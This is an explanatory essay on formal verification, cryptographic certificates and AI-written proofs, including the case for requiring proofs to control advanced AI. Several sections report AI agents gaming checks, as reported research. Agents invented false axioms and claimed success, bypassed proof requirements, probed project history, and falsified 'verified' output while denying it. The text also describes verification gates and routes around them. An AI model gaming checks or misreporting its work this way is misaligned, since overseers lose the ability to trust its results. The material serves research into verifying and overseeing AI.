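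### Short proofs of long computations

A consumer has to read an entire conventional proof, however long it is. Succinct cryptographic proofs, such as the proofs of inference described earlier, are short and quick to check even when the computation is long.

They depend on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. Suppose a prover has turned a long computation into a claim that two polynomials of degree one million are the same. If they differ and the consumer compares them at a point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, the chance that they agree there is less than one in 10³². Cryptography ensures that the prover commits to the polynomials before learning the point.

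In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes using such proofs for the actions of AI agents, such as approving an invoice. A compiler would translate a written policy into polynomials whose value is 0 if the policy is satisfied and positive if it isn't. The statement t = u becomes (t − u)². "And" becomes addition, because the sum of two non-negative values is 0 only if both are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if either factor is 0.

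Suppose an invoice has items of 40 and 60, and the policy is that the items add up to the total T and the currency code c is 1 or 2. The policy becomes

(40 + 60 − T)² + (c − 1)²(c − 2)².

For T = 100 and c = 2, the value is 0, so the agent can get a certificate. For T = 110, the value is 100, and no valid proof exists.

For a computation with repeated steps, the prover also supplies the intermediate results. To show that 2² = 4, it lists 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, with a pointer from each step to the one it depends on. A list with only the last line fails the check even though the line is true, because the evidence for it is missing.

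The receiving system would check the certificate before allowing the action. Some proof systems can also hide the prover's data, so a supplier could show that a total follows from a confidential price list without revealing the list.

Such a certificate would show only that one action met the policy, whereas one of Necula's proofs covers everything the program will ever do. An agent that approves 10,000 invoices would need 10,000 certificates, and each could be slow to generate. The guarantee also depends on cryptographic assumptions and allows a tiny chance of error. As Gabbay acknowledges, a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise, that the compiler translated it correctly or that the proof system has suitable parameters. The proposal doesn't yet include performance measurements.

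Systems such as RISC Zero can already issue a receipt showing that a particular program ran correctly and gave a particular output. Like a proof of which model wrote a file, the receipt does not show whether the code is any good.

### When a consumer needs both a signature and a proof

Necula and Lee considered having a trusted compiler sign the code it produced. They expected a signature to be faster to check than a proof, though they had not measured this. But signatures and proofs answer different questions:

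| Question about the parser | Signature | Proof of memory safety |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone change it after its release? | Answers this, if the key is secure | Does not; a changed parser may still pass |
| Who is responsible for it? | Identifies the key's owner, with a certificate | Does not |
| Can it read outside the invoice? | Does not | Shows that it cannot, if the trusted parts are correct |
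| Does it calculate the right total? | Does not | Does not, unless the policy is extended to require it |

A proof alone can be enough for a packet filter on a shared computer. The kernel's owner doesn't care who wrote the filter or whether it selects the right packets, since a wrong choice affects only the user who installed the filter. When nobody can write down precisely what a program should do, the recipient may have to rely on a signature alone.

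The company needs both a proof and a signature for its parser. The version with the minus sign in line 3 has a valid proof of memory safety but would ruin the accounts. The signature check catches it because its digest doesn't match the developers' signature. The proof protects the company from memory errors in code that the developers signed in good faith.

In a dispute, a proof by itself doesn't establish when anyone checked it or who acted on it. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system return each answer with a proof that it follows a published rule. The person or firm responsible checks the proof before acting on the answer, then records a cryptographic commitment in an append-only ledger. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The contents stay private until an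 audit, but the person or firm can't later substitute a different answer or deny having relied on the original.

Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. The method is much narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it covers only rules that a computer can decide and excludes free-form text. It also takes the inputs as given, so in the tax example a proof can show that the amount follows from the signed forms, but not that the forms are true, though the signatures identify who vouched for them.

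Finally, if the company downloads the proof checker, it needs a signature to make sure that nobody has replaced it with a program that accepts everything. Necula and Lee thought their checker was simple enough that programmers who distrusted the public version could write their own, but those programmers would still need a compiler they trusted.

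## Proofs written by AI models

AI models can now do much of the work of writing proofs, the hardest part of proof-carrying code. If a model delivers version 2.4 of the parsing library with a proof, the company still depends on the proof checker and the specification. In several projects, models have passed weak checks without proving what people wanted.

### How often models succeed

A verified program consists of code, a specification and a proof. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, the author adds hints such as loop invariants, and an automatic solver works out the rest of the proof. In Lean, the author has to write more of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares the three on the same classical algorithms.

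In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether ordinary models could write code that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny problems but 27% of the Lean problems. Part of this gap may be due to the problems themselves, which differed between the languages.

Models do better when they only have to complete a proof. In DafnyBench, a model has to restore the hints removed from 782 verified programs. The best model succeeded on 68% of them when the benchmark came out. Bursuc and colleagues report 96% for 2025, but this counts every program that at least one model solved, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that describes the same tests. The best single model reached about 89%. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues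 (2026) raised the figure to 92.7% with an agent that gets the verifier's error messages and can try up to 20 times.

Dafny has an established benchmark, but *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) finds no standard one for Lean or Verus. One candidate for Verus is VeriContest. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites its results for one group of problems on which models had to do the whole job:

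| Task | Language | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore proof hints (DafnyBench) | Dafny | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 68.5% |
| Restore proof hints (DafnyBench) | Dafny | Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny | 92.7% |
| Restore proof hints (DafnyBench) | Dafny | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 54.6% |
| Restore proof hints (DafnyBench) | Dafny | GPT-5.5 in AxDafny | 88.9% |
| Write code and proof to a specification | Dafny | Various, 2025 | 82% |
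| Write code and proof to a specification | Rust with Verus | Various, 2025 | 44% |
| Write code and proof to a specification | Lean | Various, 2025 | 27% |
| Solve competition problems with proof | Dafny | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 11.6% |
| Solve competition problems with proof | Dafny | AxDafny | 56.4% |
| Whole job, part of VeriContest | Rust with Verus | GPT-5.5 | 5.51% |
| Whole job, part of VeriContest | Rust with Verus | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.88% |

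Newer models probably do better, but comparing them with older ones is getting harder. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave its agents up to 40 rounds of feedback, whereas VeriContest's published results are for a single attempt. VeriContest's reference proofs had been public since May 2026, so a newer model's training data may have included the answers.

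A verified solution can also be too slow or use too much memory to be practical. Breen and colleagues translated the verified competition programs into Python and ran the original tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 took too long and 4 ran out of memory. Of 52 solutions to medium problems, 6 passed. No solution in either group gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on time or memory, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easy to prove correct. The translation into Python also slowed the programs down.

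### CryptoProver

Competition problems are short, and the benchmark usually supplies the specification. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) deals with code that people already rely on. The paper's system, CryptoProver, wrote a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that performs the elliptic-curve cryptography in the messaging app Signal. It did not change the library's executable code.

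People supplied the contracts of the public functions, which define what a caller may rely on, and the definitions those contracts use. They also supplied a trusted library with a specification of the number system the cryptography uses, facts about arithmetic, the standard library of Verus and 48 axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Claude Fable 5 wrote all the specifications and proofs in between. This work took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in recorded API fees. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors.

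The library's original developers report that verifying it took three people five months of focused work. CryptoProver took 11.4 hours, but that excludes the time people spent beforehand preparing the contracts and the trusted library, dividing up the work and deciding in which order to prove things. Five months is also a calendar period, and nobody recorded the hours worked, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Sun and colleagues expect that the saving in human effort is large, but they did not measure it.

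Claude Opus 4.8 completed the same task in 62.3 hours for $856.55. It also proved that the portable version of another library, RustCrypto's chacha20, meets a specification that people had written from the published standard. This took 15 minutes and cost $4.14. These are single runs on libraries that suited the method, so they don't show how often the method would work on other libraries.

A model can safely write the internal specifications as long as the public contracts are fixed. When Verus checks one part of the library, it relies only on the contracts of the other parts. If the model gives an internal function a contract that is too weak, the proof of some public function will fail, and if the contract is false, the internal function's own proof will fail. During the main run, the agent wrote one false internal specification and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample.

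### Proofs that rested on invented axioms

An early version of CryptoProver wrongly reported success. Sun and colleagues replaced every proof in a verified copy of the library with a placeholder, leaving 1,178 statements to prove. They told the agent not to change the specifications, invent axioms or break other modules. After 24 runs, which took 52.2 hours and cost $1,452, the agent reported proving 97.1% of the library.

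A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up. Ten of the 11 axioms were false for some inputs. One was the unconditional assumption that any sequence of bytes is the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. With that axiom, Verus would accept a proof that a compression routine is correct no matter what bytes the routine returns. In five other cases, a proof worked in its own module but broke proofs elsewhere. The agent had looked at the verifier's output for one module at a time, where neither problem was visible.

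In a fresh session, the model produced genuine proofs of corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. Every invented axiom that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session, in which the agent kept rereading its growing history.

Of the three instructions, the software enforced only the one against changing the specification, and the agent complied with it in all 451 rounds of work. It broke the other two. The current version of CryptoProver therefore runs eight automatic checks, called gates:

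| Gate | What makes a round fail |
|---|---|
| Admit count | The agent leaves as many placeholders as before |
| Axiom drift | It adds an axiom |
| Spec drift | It changes the specification it is supposed to prove |
| Sibling Verus | It breaks another file it edited or the surrounding module |
| Tooling drift | It edits the verifier's settings or CryptoProver's own tools |
| Git recovery | It reads source code from the project's history, where it might find the original proof |
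| Frozen edit | It changes a file that the experiment has fixed |
| Forbidden construct | It adds a command that makes Verus accept a claim without proof |

CryptoProver computes these results from the files and the agent's logged commands, not the agent's report. It needs several gates because each has gaps. The axiom gate, for example, compares only the names of axioms, so an agent could keep an axiom's name and change its statement. In the main experiment, the gate for fixed files covers this gap. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still find a bypass they haven't thought of.

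They also gave Claude Fable 5 the main task without CryptoProver's tools and gates. It worked for 7.42 hours, cost $1,117.17 and claimed to have finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. It had also tried 38 times to look into the project's history.

Even proofs written without cheating can fail when combined. In one test, parallel copies of the agent proved 11 of the 23 statements in a file, each assuming the other statements were true. The combined proofs were circular, so Verus rejected the file.

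### When the specification is wrong

No gate of this kind helps if people have fixed the wrong specification. Suppose the invoicing program needs a routine that sorts numbers, and a developer specifies only that the output b must be in order. In Dafny, a model could meet that requirement with this program:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
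{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with "ensures" requires every number in b to be no greater than the numbers after it. The program always returns an empty list, which has no numbers that could be out of order. The proof is correct, but the company loses its data. The developer could try stricter specifications:

| Specification | Permitted output for the input 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
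| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and made up of numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, and each number occurs as often as in the input | Only 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification determines the output, but it still allows a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds one in order. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. If the company sorts invoices by date, the developer also has to specify the order of invoices with the same date.

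A reviewer can find some of these mistakes by checking whether a specification rejects obviously wrong answers. This is harder for an invoice parser, because someone first has to think of the wrong answers. The problem can get worse when a model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, explains that if the verifier's approval is the reward, the specification "ensures true", which every program satisfies, can score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. SpecRL therefore gives such empty specifications no reward.

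### Defects that survive a proof

Even when every proof is correct, a program can contain defects that no specification covers. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and prove security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The verifier proved 49,280 statements about the software, which also includes one module written by a person. For a few components, such as hash functions and AES encryption, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For most of the others, they show only that the code will not fail with a run-time error, such as a number too large for its variable.

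The collection includes a program for SSH, the standard for remote logins. SSH derives encryption keys by hashing several values in the order K, H, X, session ID, but the agent used K, X, H, session ID. The verifier accepted the code because nobody had included the order in the formal specification, so no proof covered it. In a test against OpenSSH, an independent program, the two computers appeared to connect normally, but the first encrypted packet failed.

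Philipp found another mistake in an implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging keys. The code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version. Tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification was arguably missing, since the proofs for this component covered only run-time errors.

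The agent also tried to avoid difficult proofs. In one early project, it told the verifier to assume statements it could not prove, and then reported success. Philipp found this in a review and prohibited it. Later the agent instead used a setting that excludes sections of code from verification. The setting has legitimate uses, so Philipp did not ban it outright and has to rely on written instructions and human review.

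The saving in labor was still large. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp puts the overall saving at 20 to 40 times, but this is a single comparison.

A program can be insecure even if its output is always correct. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one and stops at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures how long it takes can work out the password one character at a time. This is a side channel, a way for information to leak through timing, power use or some other effect outside the program's intended output. Philipp's proofs do not cover timing, so the agents' code had to pass separate timing tests.

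Studies of older verified software found the same pattern. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which coordinate several computers. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code that connected the systems to the outside world, and none were in the verified protocols. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

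In another case, the proof was correct but did not cover the attack. Researchers had proved the security of the handshake in WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, but their proof did not address when a device installs its keys. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make a device reinstall a key it had already used, which exposed its traffic.

### Checking the solver

The verification tool can be wrong. Verus turns each claim about a program into a query for z3, an automatic solver, which searches for a case where the claim is false. If z3 finds one, anyone can check it. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such case exists, Verus accepts the claim without checking a proof. The company would therefore have to trust z3, a large program with a history of wrong answers, and an agent could try to exploit such an error to get its code approved.

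Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents modify z3 so that it issues a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. Suppose a solver claims that no choice of x and y makes all four of these statements true:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs two more steps:

5. x is true. If it were false, y would have to be true by statement 1 and false by statement 2.
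6. Contradiction. Since x is true, y has to be true by statement 3 and false by statement 4.

The certificate names the earlier statements that each step uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

The agents wrote two checkers for each certificate format. They proved one correct in Isabelle, a system with a small proof checker of its own. They wrote the other in Rust for speed and proved it correct in Verus. A query from Verus counts as certified only if both checkers accept the certificate, except that queries about fixed-length binary numbers and floating-point numbers have only one checker, built with Isabelle.

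The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, 3,710 with both checkers and 16 with only one. Certification took about as long as the original verification. Three of the packages were the new Rust checkers, so their own proofs no longer depend on z3 being correct. The other 17 were small examples that Philipp or an agent had written, so the result is little evidence of how much outside code the system could handle.

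The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. People had to review 5,084 lines of specifications, including the copies used by the Rust checkers. The specifications took several attempts. Reviewing agents rejected the formal description of Verus's intermediate language in four of six reviews, although the agents' tool had reported complete success each time. In one of these cases, two parts of the system interpreted the same symbol differently, and a false proof was certified.

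Philipp also tested existing solvers and checkers and found defects in many of them:

| Program | Type | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | Proof checker | Accepts a final contradiction with no justification |
| drat-trim | Proof checker | Reads −010 as −8 because of the leading zero, and so accepts a false proof |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | Proof checker | Treats a statement that is always true as evidence for something else |
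| z3 | Solver | Reports that a solvable problem about sets has no solution |
| clasp | Solver | Reports no solution for a problem that has two |
| Boolector, Bitwuzla 0.9.1 | Solvers | Misread some definitions and so give wrong answers |
| Sundance | Solver | Ignores commands that withdraw a statement, and so proves something about a different problem |

According to Philipp, none of these defects affects the certified queries. By 21 November 2026, the clasp maintainers had fixed both defects Philipp reported to them, and the z3 maintainers had fixed two of three.

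### Six leaks and a list of what remains trusted

Philipp then tested whether an agent could get the system to approve false claims. The plan was to let AI agents attack it freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Philipp used a fixed list of attacks instead. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary tools around them had six gaps:

- Agents could not change a protected specification with the editing tools, but could do so with simple shell commands.
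- The tool that looks for skipped proofs missed one in a file with an unusual extension.
- It also missed one that the attacker had split across two lines.
- Nothing rejected tests that test nothing.
- Nothing required agents to check that Verus had translated its claims into queries correctly.
- An attacker could alter the code that prints the result so that it printed "verified" for a rejected proof.

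An attacking agent found the last gap before the free-form test ended. It saved the change to the project, then reported that it had created nothing.

Philipp closed all six gaps, and the same attacks then failed, but a new variant might still work. The protective tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could write a short Python program to change both a protected file and the record that protects it.

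Philipp publishes a list of what users still have to trust:

- the specifications, and the match between the Isabelle versions and their copies in the Rust checkers
- Isabelle's proof checker and code generator, and the compilers
- the part of Verus that reads Rust code, and its standard library, for which 87 proofs still depend on z3
- the programs that read the input and print the result
- a few steps in the mathematical argument that no machine has checked
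- for clasp's problems, the preparation of the problem before it reaches the solver
- the tools that protect the specifications and enforce the process

Attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine are outside the system's scope. The entry on Verus is serious because Philipp knows of three bugs in Verus that let an ordinary program pass with a false claim. With these bugs, z3 correctly answers the wrong query, so the certificate doesn't help. Philipp replies that the checkers don't use the affected features, and that an Isabelle checker that doesn't depend on Verus also examines every certificate. This protects the certificates, but it would not help a company that used Verus to verify its own parser.

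### The case for running only proved code

Some researchers want society to depend on such proofs for much more than libraries. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that people can control an AI far more intelligent than themselves only if they require it to prove that what it does is safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is also one of the researchers behind the vericoding benchmark. The argument goes as follows:

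1. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.
2. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a system that can express nearly all of mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.
3. People can therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as they control the specification and the proof checker.
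4. If the chips that run powerful AI refuse all code without a valid proof, neither the AI nor a malicious user can get around the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, because they don't expect to prove much about neural networks directly. The AI would either write the code itself or derive it by analyzing the network's inner workings. They would apply this approach first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them.

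Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI, partly because of a theorem by Kurt Gödel. It implies that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. But a proof may exist even if nobody has found it. A computer with a gigabyte of memory has so many possible states that it could be safe even though the only proofs are too long to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without a known proof, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

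### Objections and replies

Many requirements are hard to put into a specification. Nobody knows how to state "don't harm humans" in formal logic, and the sorting example shows how easily people leave something out of a much simpler rule. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proofs can already do a lot of good where the requirements are clear, as in computer security. They consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But the attacker at DigiCert worked from the computer of an employee who had already logged in, and many npm attackers used stolen tokens. A system could meet that specification and still allow these attacks. The reply supports using proofs for particular components, but it doesn't show that people can specify everything a powerful AI must not do.

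Side channels are a problem even when the specification is right. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the methods of cryptography to hardware, with formal models of what an attacker can do and sensors that erase secret keys if someone tampers with a device. This would help against the attacks that those models cover. The researchers who broke Java's protections with a heat lamp used an effect its designers had left out, and a more intelligent attacker would presumably find other such effects.

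The physical world is harder to model than a chip. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that formal methods can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of the world. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences that have been proven safe. A computer can prove that a sequence is not on a list of known dangers, but it would need an accurate model of the human body to prove that a new sequence is harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a computation can approximate any physical system and that researchers could calculate limits on the error. They list this among the problems still to solve.

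Scale was probably the most common objection in 2023, when proving a small operating system correct took people years. Tegmark and Omohundro answered that AI would find the proofs, and that people would need to understand only the specification and the checker. CryptoProver is good evidence for this, since its agents proved a widely used library correct in hours. But AxDafny verified only 28% of the hard competition problems, and nobody has yet turned a large language model into ordinary code that a verifier could handle. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can explain its own knowledge this way, and that the safeguards might then come too late.
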